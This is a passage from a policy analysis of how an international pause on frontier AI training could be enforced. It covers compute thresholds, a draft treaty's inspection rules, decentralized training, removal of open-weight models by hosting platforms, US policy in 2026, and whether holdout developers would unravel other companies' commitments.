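| Draft treaty: limit on training new models | 10²⁴ | 320 | $1.9 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,900 | $11 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | $19 million |
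| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 21,000 | $130 million |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $190 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | $950 million |

Kimi K2.5's training compute was 58% of the EU's threshold and 6% of California's. This is typical of the open-weight models for which Epoch AI has estimates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were each trained with between 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is an exception. Kimi K3 has far more parameters than K2.5 and may have crossed the EU's threshold, but Epoch AI's table has no estimate for it.

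A pause that banned only runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have stopped GPT-5 but allowed most of the open-weight models that trailed it by a few months. To stop K2.5 as well, with some margin for error, the threshold would have to be around 3 or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That threshold would come close to stopping Marin, whose team has ten full-time staff.

### The draft treaty's rules

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets even lower thresholds. It would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To enforce these limits, the treaty would require any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them into these facilities,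 and would then update their registers at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval.

The parties to the treaty would be countries, so Moonshot, Ai2 and Covenant AI could not join. They could not opt out either, because each government would promise to stop everyone within its borders. The United States and China would lead, each with a veto. Countries that stayed outside would find it very hard to buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join.

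Scher and colleagues give the example of a university department with three servers of eight H100s each in one building, which would count as a cluster that must be declared. At the speed assumed above, the 24 chips would take more than three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the department could hardly break the main rule. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in 12 days. Before starting a run of that size, the department would have to hand over its training code and data and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, so the department couldn't test a new training method at that scale. It would keep ownership of its chips, though it might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

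Marin's 535-billion-parameter training run would be illegal, since it uses 2.7 times the limit for new models. Its earlier models, at up to 10²³ FLOP, would have been legal with the inspectors' approval. The new run is about the easiest in the world to inspect, because the team publishes its code, data and results as it goes. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) even announced that pre-training should finish on 1 December and predicted how well the model would score. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing, so one donor could have prevented the run by declining, without any treaty.

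A small firm that adapts published models faces a different limit. Under the draft, all further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, and no such run may exceed 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this limit even for models whose weights are already public. At the rent assumed above, a firm could do up to about $19,000 worth of training on Kimi K2.5 without approval, and up to about $190,000 with it. Adapting a model to draft legal documents would usually fit within these limits. Work on the scale that produced GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 might exceed them, although Z.ai's computing budget for it is unknown.

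The 120-day deadline is too long for a short pause. In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leaders by four months, so if the leaders stopped on the day the treaty took effect, a developer that kept up its old pace could catch up before the registers were complete. The leaders would do better to wait until the large clusters were under inspection, which Scher and colleagues think could happen much sooner than the rest.

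### What inspectors could find

According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find because of their size and power consumption, and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find too. It is unclear how easily one with 1,000 chips could be found, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Grok 4's training run would be easy to find, but one like Kimi K2.5's, with about 1,900 chips, is much closer to the size at which detection is uncertain. Physical searches therefore work best against the companies most likely to have joined a pause, and less well against the open-weight companies just behind them.

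This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to its buyer.

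Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how the chips are being used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs every job and a verifier repeats some of them to check the log. The data centre passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Low thresholds catch more developers, but they leave inspectors almost no room for error. For example, a data centre with 2,000 H100s has 4.3 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run like Kimi K2.5's needs 4 million, so the data centre can rule one out by accounting for just 7% of its chip-hours. It has to account for 84% to rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 99.8% to rule out one of 10²² FLOP.

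The verifier also has to repeat the jobs without learning the data centre's secrets, and to tell training apart from running a finished model for customers. Most of the technology for this does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an agreement, three of them technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure, for example, power use. They expect that a determined country could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. Governments could start these soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. Scher and Thiergart are a little more hopeful about the near term, because inspectors with physical access to a data centre can often make up for missing technology.

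Baker and colleagues limit their study to computations that use thousands of chips for several months. Kimi K2.5's training was at the lower edge of that range, and a university department's work is far below it. Their conclusion that verification could eventually work therefore provides little evidence about small laboratories or volunteer networks.

Research is harder to detect than training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from research on fewer than eight H100s, and knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Testing whether a method works at the frontier therefore takes more chips, which makes the research easier to detect.

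Open developers are easier to monitor than secretive ones in one respect, because they publish their work. Scher suggests that inspectors monitor public research, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear science. This would reveal a method only after it was public, so Scher also lists review before publication. Such review would probably work for a university, but it would be a drastic change for a group like EleutherAI or Marin, whose members discuss unfinished work in public every day. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

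### Training on scattered machines

These forms of enforcement assume that somebody has many chips in one place, or at least rents them under one name. In decentralized training, the machines may belong to many people, none of whom has to place a large order.

Ordinary training needs fast connections. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different examples, and after every step the copies exchange the changes they have calculated. Over a typical home connection, Epoch AI estimates, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in this way would take 5,000 years. Researchers got around the problem in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training:

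1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
2. Each trains its own copy separately, on its own share of the data, for up to 500 steps.
3. Each works out how far its weights have moved in total and sends only that.
4. The system averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to everyone for the next round.

Participants who exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step send about one five-hundredth as much. In the Covenant-72B run, infrequent exchanges and compression together cut traffic by a factor of over 4,000.

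Infrequent synchronisation makes training less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and an average of several good solutions can be worse than any one of them. Epoch AI reports that going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the computing. If the trend continued to 10,000 groups, decentralized developers would need six times as much computing as a data centre for the same result.

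The largest runs are still small. The parameter and token counts in the table are the developers' figures, and the compute for Consilience and Covenant-72B is calculated with the formula given earlier.

| Decentralized run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Kimi K2.5 used | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 97 times as much | 8,300 times |
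| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 20 times | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 12 times | 1,100 times |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | 190 times | 16,000 times |

Covenant-72B was the largest when it came out in March 2026, according to Lidin and colleagues. The last entry comes from *Agora* (2026), which describes a run from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The company trained on its own machines for the first 5,000 steps, then opened the run to anyone.

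Covenant-72B used a twelfth of Kimi K2.5's compute but performs like a model from 2023, so the two are much further apart in ability than in compute. Much of the difference in ability must come from data, training methods and post-training. A supplier can't withhold any of these, and a decentralized group could improve all of them without more chips.

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. Decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubts that they will. The participants would have to assemble an enormous number of chips, and frontier companies, which can afford their own data centres, have little reason to help. At twentyfold growth, the largest decentralized run should by now have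 used around 10²⁵ FLOP. Both 2026 runs in the table fell far short of that, though two runs are weak evidence of a slowdown.

Past projects suggest how far the growth could go. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that the same capacity could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training took and twice the EU's threshold. But Folding@home's computers worked on separate pieces of a problem, while computers training a model together have to keep merging their results, so a training network would get less out of the same machines. Epoch AI also considers Bitcoin, whose network cost about $30 billion to build. That would buy enough AI chips for a frontier training run, but Bitcoin's miners invested because they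 expected to be paid.

Decentralized training runs escape today's thresholds because they are small. Covenant-72B used about 5% of the compute at which the EU's rules begin. A stricter regime could cover such runs fairly easily. Under the draft treaty, Covenant-72B would have needed approval because it exceeded 10²² FLOP. Each participant had at least eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so even one participant's equipment would have been large enough to declare. The treaty also counts chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, wherever they are.

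Covenant-72B also relied on one American company, Cloudflare, for the storage through which participants exchanged their changes to the model. Cloudflare could have closed their accounts. Because anyone could join the network, an official could have signed up and seen which model the group was training and how far it had got, but could not have ordered the participants to stop unless their own governments had made the work illegal.

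The draft treaty would do that and also restrict some research, including decentralized training methods that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Covenant AI all do research that could fall under this ban, whatever the size of their models, so they would have more reason than almost anyone to oppose the treaty.

Post-training suits scattered machines better than pre-training does. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the best ones. Different machines can produce these attempts without communicating with each other, and they don't need the latest version of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A group that starts from a strong published model can therefore skip pre-training, the part of the work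 that most needs a data centre. But Prime Intellect went back to a centralized cluster for its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3. Companies like this seem to prefer having their chips in one place when they can get them.

A rich company could also spread a training run over many sites. Rahman, of MIRI, concludes that distributed training could let a well-resourced developer get around compute thresholds unless regulators change how they register hardware. He recommends chip tracking, financial investigation and protection for whistleblowers. Such a developer has managers, a budget and employees who might talk, so a government that found it would know whom to prosecute. Frontier companies may also spread their runs simply to get enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a run over a dozen sites that together draw 10 gigawatts, but sites of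 that size would be hard to hide.

The long-term outlook is less certain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade. Epoch AI expects decentralized projects to remain behind the frontier until at least 2030. These predictions are compatible, and neither is a serious objection to a pause of a year or two that begins soon. They matter more for the halt that Scher and colleagues describe, which could last for decades.

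### Owned chips, Chinese suppliers and better algorithms

Suppliers have the most power over developers that rent chips, because they can end a rental within days. A developer that owns its chips needs nothing more from the seller. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, for example, could train another Apertus model on its Alps supercomputer even if every chip company refused to deal with it. Chips usually stay in use for a few years, so a ban on sales would have little effect during a six-month pause but a large effect over ten years.

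The stock of chips already in use is also very large, equivalent to 15.7 million H100s worldwide in December 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. A training run like Kimi K2.5's needs about one 8,000th of that stock for three months. Governments would have to bring nearly all of it under inspection to be confident that no such run was going on.

American suppliers have the least influence over Chinese developers, which matter most here. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba can use Chinese cloud providers, including Alibaba itself, and China has a growing chip industry. A US law that made Amazon and Microsoft check their customers would cover Reflection, Arcee and any foreign developer that rented from them, but only Beijing could make a Chinese data centre turn Moonshot away. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused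 alone, and that someone else would catch up in a couple of years if the two countries paused together but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere.

China's participation would make enforcement much easier, because the strongest open-weight developers are companies with known premises in China, and the government there can inspect them whenever it likes. Chinese officials could check Moonshot's computing more easily than American officials could check a start-up that was prepared to go to court. The difficulty would be convincing Washington that they had done so, which is why the draft treaty gives each country's inspectors access to the other's facilities.

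Better algorithms weaken every fixed compute threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training a model as good as Kimi K2.5 would take 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year. After about 19 months, it would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft treaty's limit would no longer prevent it. After a little over two years, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's would be enough.

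Regulators can lower the thresholds in response. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts to lower them whenever a model matches earlier ones with less computing. The EU's law already lets the European Commission change its threshold without a full vote in parliament. But each reduction covers more universities and small firms, and inspectors have to find smaller clusters. To keep pace with a threefold annual improvement in efficiency, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and one after two and a half.

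Restricting research would slow this improvement, so Scher and colleagues include it in their treaty. Inspectors would find this the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, and open developers, who share their methods on principle, would find it the hardest to accept. If the improvement continued regardless, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues don't know whether governments could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

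## Enforcement through hosting platforms and inference providers

A model trained despite a pause still has to reach users. Other companies usually store and distribute the files, run the model and handle the payments, and any of them could refuse. They would be acting only after the model exists, but they would not need inspectors or a search for hidden chips.

### From upload to use

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face on 27 July. The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Hugging Face, an American company, could have rejected the upload or deleted it later. But the description that accompanies the weights (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*) also links to ModelScope, a similar platform that Alibaba runs. China blocks Hugging Face (404 Media, *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*), so many Chinese users would have gone to ModelScope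 anyway. An American company and a Chinese one would both have had to refuse K3 to keep it off the main platforms. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, mostly holds the code that goes with a model, so a refusal there would have been only an inconvenience.

Users can upload a downloaded model to another site, creating a mirror, or share it through BitTorrent, where each person who downloads a file passes pieces of it on to others. A short link identifies the file, and no central server holds it, so there is nobody to send a removal request to. Developers can also publish this way from the start, as Mistral did in December 2023 when it released Mixtral 8x7B by posting a torrent link on social media.

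Most users never handle the weights themselves. They pay an inference provider, which runs the model on its own chips. On the day Moonshot published K3, seven providers were already selling access to it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for inference. Each could have refused to host the model, and outsiders could have checked, because providers advertise the models they sell. A customer can get around a refusal by renting chips and running the model privately. The cloud company would then have to find out what the customer was running, which is harder than checking how many chips the customer rented.

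Payment companies can refuse to handle money for any of these businesses. That threatens a site that depends on subscriptions but doesn't affect a volunteer who shares a torrent. Someone who has both the model files and enough hardware doesn't need any of these companies.

### What the platforms may remove

Hugging Face could join a pause without changing its terms. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) let it remove content it has a concern about "at any time, at our sole discretion" and close an account with or without cause. According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies, the removal clause was still there in May 2026. GitHub's terms also let it suspend any account without giving a reason. ModelScope has to obey Chinese regulators, who could order it to delete a model regardless of its terms.

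The same Hugging Face terms make a release hard to reverse. A developer who makes a model public grants every user an irrevocable licence to copy it and build on it through the platform. If the developer closes the account, Hugging Face deletes the developer's pages but not other users' copies.

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a separate content policy that bans malicious code and content designed to damage systems or break into them. These bans would probably cover a model fine-tuned only for hacking, but probably not GLM-5.3, since it is a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records a duty to reduce risks before uploading, but that duty covers only material that sexually exploits children or promotes terrorism.

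None of the clauses ConductAtlas quotes limits a model's general capability or mentions a pause. The closest is a catch-all that lets Hugging Face moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. ConductAtlas points out that this clause gives no criteria, process or notice period. Hugging Face could therefore remove a model because its developer had broken a pause, but it has not promised to, so nobody planning a pause could count on it.

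In practice, Hugging Face tolerates models without safeguards. Özcan and colleagues found thousands on the platform from which users had deliberately removed every safeguard. According to *Hugging Face*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, a partner company routinely scans uploads for malicious code. These scans protect people who download the files but don't show what a model can do. Users can report a model, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a report opens a public discussion. Reporting that a new model could help someone build a weapon would therefore also publicize that capability.

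Discretion also makes removal unpredictable. Hugging Face took down several models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, and one of its founders objected to their political purpose, but 404 Media found that it still hosted equivalent models of Joe Biden. If the platform treated two developers' models this differently during a pause, the developer whose model was removed would have good reason to doubt that the same rule applied to everyone.

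### Withdrawn and leaked models

In June 2022 the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on posts from an internet forum notorious for racist abuse. Within days, Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded it more than a thousand times, and a copy later appeared on the Internet Archive.

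In the next case, Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers, but about a week later someone leaked them as a torrent. Meta sent removal requests to sites that carried the files or helped people download them, but the torrent kept circulating. Within days of the leak, a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. That July, Meta itself released the next generation, Llama 2, to the public.

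In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then users had downloaded copies, and the licence allowed redistribution, so they could lawfully upload the model to Hugging Face again. Inference providers kept selling access to the largest version long after the withdrawal.

The largest removal came in 2025, when payment companies pressured Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models. Many of its models reproduced real people's likenesses, and people used them to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai announced a ban in May and deleted at least 50,000 models. It gave uploaders brief notice, which volunteers used to save as many models as they could. They uploaded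 more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under names like "Test model".

To help people find these copies, the volunteers built a website that searches by a model's old name, old address or hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and Civitai had used hashes to identify its models. A platform can also use hashes to block files it has already removed, but this stops only exact copies, because changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later found many of the deleted models still on Hugging Face, which had not banned the main uploaders' accounts.

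The surviving copies on Hugging Face amount to roughly a tenth of what Civitai deleted, so the payment companies reduced the supply, or at least made most of it much harder to find. This helps reduce casual misuse, but it does much less for a pause, because a developer needs only one copy of a model to continue training it.

These four cases probably make removal look less effective than it is, since the removal of a model that nobody had saved would not have been reported. But people would save a new open-weight model close to the frontier during a pause. K3's 1.56 TB would fit on an ordinary 2 TB disk, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download it in about three and a half hours. The platform would have to act before the download page opened to prevent copies.

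Delaying a model's release has kept others from copying it for as long as the developer was willing to wait. Nobody outside Z.ai could copy GLM-5.3 while the company withheld the weights, and nobody outside OpenAI could copy gpt-oss after its release was postponed in July 2025 for more testing, until the weights came out. A hosting platform could do something similar by keeping every very large upload private until someone had reviewed it. This rule would work on developers who want Hugging Face's audience, but a developer determined to publish could post a torrent link instead, as Mistral did.

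### The hardware to run a model

Storing a large model is cheap, but running it is not. A chip has to hold the weights in its own fast memory to use them quickly. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits each, so the weights need

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 TB.

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so 18 could just hold K3 at this estimated size. The published files are somewhat larger, partly because the number format adds a scaling factor for each small block of weights. They total 1.56 TB, which requires 20 chips. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, and H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum is three servers, or 24 chips.

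At the earlier estimate of $2.75 per H100-hour, renting 24 chips costs $66 an hour, or about $48,000 a month. Most providers charged $15 per million output tokens when K3 came out, so the same money would buy about 3.2 billion tokens, ignoring the smaller charge for input. Only a very heavy user would save money by renting the chips instead. Someone willing to wait longer for answers could keep most of the weights in cheaper ordinary memory, since K3 uses only 104 billion parameters at a time. If every inference provider refused to run K3, most of its users would lose access, although companies and universities with their own servers would not.

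Moonshot has kept some control over those providers. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any twelve months, counting its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison notes that the earlier K2 licence only required large businesses to display the model's name. If Moonshot joined a pause, it could refuse to sign such agreements for a model it had already published. But it might have to sue a provider that ignored the licence, and smaller providers would not need its permission.

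This kind of control doesn't reach small models, which people can run on their own hardware. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B has about 30 billion parameters, which take up 15 GB at 4 bits each. That fits easily on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on this kind of card, which cost under $2,500, lagged the frontier by 6 to 12 months. For example, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index at the time, while OpenAI's o1, released almost eight months earlier, had scored 52.

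The lag is probably longer in practical work, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks. Even so, the finding suggests that inference providers control access to a given level of capability only for a limited time. If providers refused to run a new model as good as K3, someone might, within a year or so, publish a model of similar ability that ran on a home computer. This assumes that companies like Alibaba keep training small models and have strong models to learn from. A pause that covered those companies would keep the providers' refusal effective for longer.

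### Release rules and the decision to train

Hosting platforms and inference providers deal with finished models, so their rules cannot by themselves enforce a pause on development. If Moonshot trained a successor to K3 during a pause and did not release the weights, Hugging Face would have nothing to remove. Moonshot could sell access from its own servers, as it did with K3 for ten days, or use the model privately to help build the next one.

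Refusing to distribute a model slows developers who would have built on it, such as Cursor and most volunteer groups, but only if the refusal comes before the first public copy exists.

A supporter of hosting rules might reply that developers will not pay to train models they do not expect to distribute. This argument has some merit. According to Özcan and colleagues, developers publish weights partly because doing so encourages others to adopt a model and can increase demand for their other products. A model that nobody may host or run would achieve neither. Reflection and Arcee, whose appeal rests on open weights, would find it hard to justify an expensive training run for such a model to their investors.

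The argument is weaker for a temporary pause, because a developer can train now and publish later. Suppose a model costs 50 to train, would earn 100 if released at once, and loses 5 for each month of delay as newer models overtake it. After a six-month ban on releases it would still earn 70, more than it cost to train. The developer would decide not to train it only if it expected the ban to last more than ten months. The pause would also slow the model's loss of value, since the leading companies would not be releasing newer models. If the model lost only 2 a month, the developer would have to expect a ban of more than 25 months before deciding not to train.

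Some developers would have reasons to train models even if hosting platforms and inference providers refused to carry them. Alibaba can use a model in its own products, and Beijing may want Chinese companies to keep up whether or not foreigners can download their work. If only American companies refused to carry its models, Moonshot would still have ModelScope and its Chinese customers. The threat of refusal is most convincing against developers that depend on American customers and have little else to sell.

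Blocking distribution could also lead a company to keep working on its model in private, where outsiders couldn't test it. Organisers of a pause would then know less about how close the company was to the frontier, which they need to know to judge whether the pause is still safe.

### US policy on open-weight models in 2026

The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models before release stems from an executive order that Trump signed on 3 June. Officials previewed the framework to companies on 4 August. It tests mainly for dangerous hacking skills. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, and does not clearly define either condition. During a review, the developer would store the model under high security, limit its employees' access and log who used it. The framework explicitly places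 no restrictions on open models after release.

The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told the companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. Nine days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level capability. The change remains unconfirmed, and the framework was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

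For a pause, testing before release would be more useful than any removal rule, because it happens while the developer still has the only copy. In June, according to Tech Brew, the government abruptly put export controls on Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could carry out such an order, but no company could carry one out for every copy of K3. The current framework is voluntary, though, and a developer that rejects a pause has little reason to volunteer for a review that might delay its model.

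The US government has considered tougher measures against Chinese models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) warned in July that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) lists several other options, and members of Congress have since added two proposals on government purchasing.

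| Measure | Whom it would restrict | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Host Chinese models only with a security guarantee and liability for breaches | American hosts and inference providers | Considered in 2025; no order issued |
| Put Chinese developers on the Entity List, which effectively requires a licence for access | Americans who deal with a listed developer | No listing by mid-October 2026 |
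| Official advice against using Chinese models | Nobody, since it would be only advice | Considered; unresolved in August 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced on 1 October 2026; not law by mid-October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | Proposed; not law by mid-October 2026 |

The October positions come from *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), which found no general ban on commercial use. The two bills would still have effects outside government. The FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software built on a restricted Chinese model. Cursor, whose Composer 2 is based on Kimi K2.5, might then have to choose between that model and its federal customers. Section 1651 also covers models substantially derived from a restricted one by fine-tuning, distillation,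 merging or storing the weights at lower precision. This closes a loophole, but officials would need a reliable way to tell where a renamed model came from.

All these measures single out models by their country of origin. To enforce a pause, a government could most easily adapt the liability rule, for instance by making inference providers liable for harm from any model first published after the pause began. Providers would probably drop such models without waiting for an order, because one lawsuit could cost more than the model earned. Older models like K3 would stay available. A developer could try to pass off a new model as a small update to an old one, so someone would still have to compare the two.

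Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* quotes Amodei as opposing a ban on Chinese open models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is a convincing argument about misuse, since a criminal gang can download the weights by torrent and run them on its own servers. It is less convincing as an argument about a pause, because the people who pay for a model are mostly legitimate businesses, which obey the law and buy from known providers. A ban could therefore cost Moonshot much of its American revenue.

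Besides mandatory safety tests, Amodei has called for tighter chip controls and action against industrial-scale distillation. In November, after his call, the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been able to use from abroad, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Those rules affect what Moonshot can train next, but American companies can still legally download and run the weights it has already published.

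## Whether defection by open developers undoes the others' promises

Suppliers, hosting platforms and governments can slow an open-weight developer that rejects a pause, but they probably can't stop every one. Some critics, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, conclude that the leading companies would only hurt themselves by holding back. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap.

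Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Some open-weight developers continue after the leading companies have stopped.
2. They catch up before the pause ends.
3. The companies that stopped lose their lead, and the world is no safer, because someone builds the dangerous models anyway.
4. One of those companies gives up and resumes work. Its rivals had promised to hold back only while it did, so they resume too.

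### How well the argument holds up

Some developers will almost certainly continue, but the effect on the others' promises depends heavily on which ones. A company that has paused has reason to resume if a holdout could take its customers or cause a disaster on its own. Volunteers who are three years behind can do neither, so the holdout would have to be close to the frontier. Today that means companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, not decentralized groups. Even a holdout may show some restraint. Axios reported that while Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights in August, it let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments.

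Whether such a company catches up depends on how long the pause lasts and how much the company relies on the leaders. A company that starts four to seven months behind and moves at half its old pace needs 8 to 14 months to catch up. The essay *America First* cites independent researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what explains Moonshot's success with so few resources. The essay argues that if the estimate is anywhere near right, pacing American companies would probably slow open models in other countries too.

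In July, Anthropic made the stronger claim that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation can bring Chinese companies within a few months of the frontier but no closer. If so, Moonshot could approach a paused frontier without overtaking it, and Anthropic would have less to fear from a pause than its leaders suggest. But Anthropic was describing an American frontier that keeps moving, and a frozen one takes less compute to reach every year as algorithms improve. Chip controls therefore protect the leaders quite well in a pause of a few months, but much less well in one of several years.

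The claim that the world would be no safer is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the leaders are six months away from a dangerous capability, and the most advanced holdout is four months behind them. Without a pause, the capability arrives in six months. If the leaders stop today, the capability arrives in ten months if the holdout keeps its old pace, or twenty if it slows to half that pace. The pause therefore delays the capability by 4 to 14 months. There would be no delay only if the holdout sped up to at least 1⅔ times its old pace.

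Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. By that standard, a 14-month delay might be long enough to be useful, but a 4-month delay would not. The holdout would also have to adopt what the others had learned, since it would be building the dangerous model. A developer that rejected the pause may not be very interested in their results.

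The loss of the lead is real, but its importance is hard to judge. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. It finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A company can count the customers it loses, but it is much less clear what a government loses if the best Chinese model is a few points ahead on a benchmark for half a year.

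The argument is strongest in its last step, in which one company's exit releases the others. Suppose four companies have paused, and each has promised to hold back as long as the other three do. One of them would resume if its lead over the nearest holdout fell to three months. The others would wait until their leads fell to two months, one month and zero. When the holdout is three months behind, the first company resumes. The other three can then resume on the same day, even though their leads are still larger than those at which they would have resumed on their own. The pause therefore ends when the first company resumes, and the wording of each company's promise determines how far its lead must shrink before it may do so.

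### Three reciprocity clauses

The companies could make their promises depend on other developers in at least three ways. Suppose "near the frontier" means within three months of it, at the pre-pause pace of progress.

- *Universal clause.* The companies pause only while every developer has stopped.
- *Margin clause.* The companies pause only while every developer within three months of the frontier has stopped.
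- *Tripwire clause.* The companies pause whatever others do, until a developer outside the agreement comes within three months of the frontier.

The Anthropic Institute's June essay comes closest to a margin clause, but it doesn't state the margin.

"Three months" needs a careful definition, because the usual way of measuring a lag is misleading during a pause. Suppose the frontier stops on 1 January, and on 1 July Moonshot publishes a model as good as the best closed model of the previous 1 November. Raschka's method, which counts back from the publication date, would put Moonshot eight months behind, but Moonshot would need only two more months of progress at the old pace to catch up. Measured by the calendar, a holdout's lag can never be shorter than the pause, so a tripwire based on it would not trigger when the companies needed it to.

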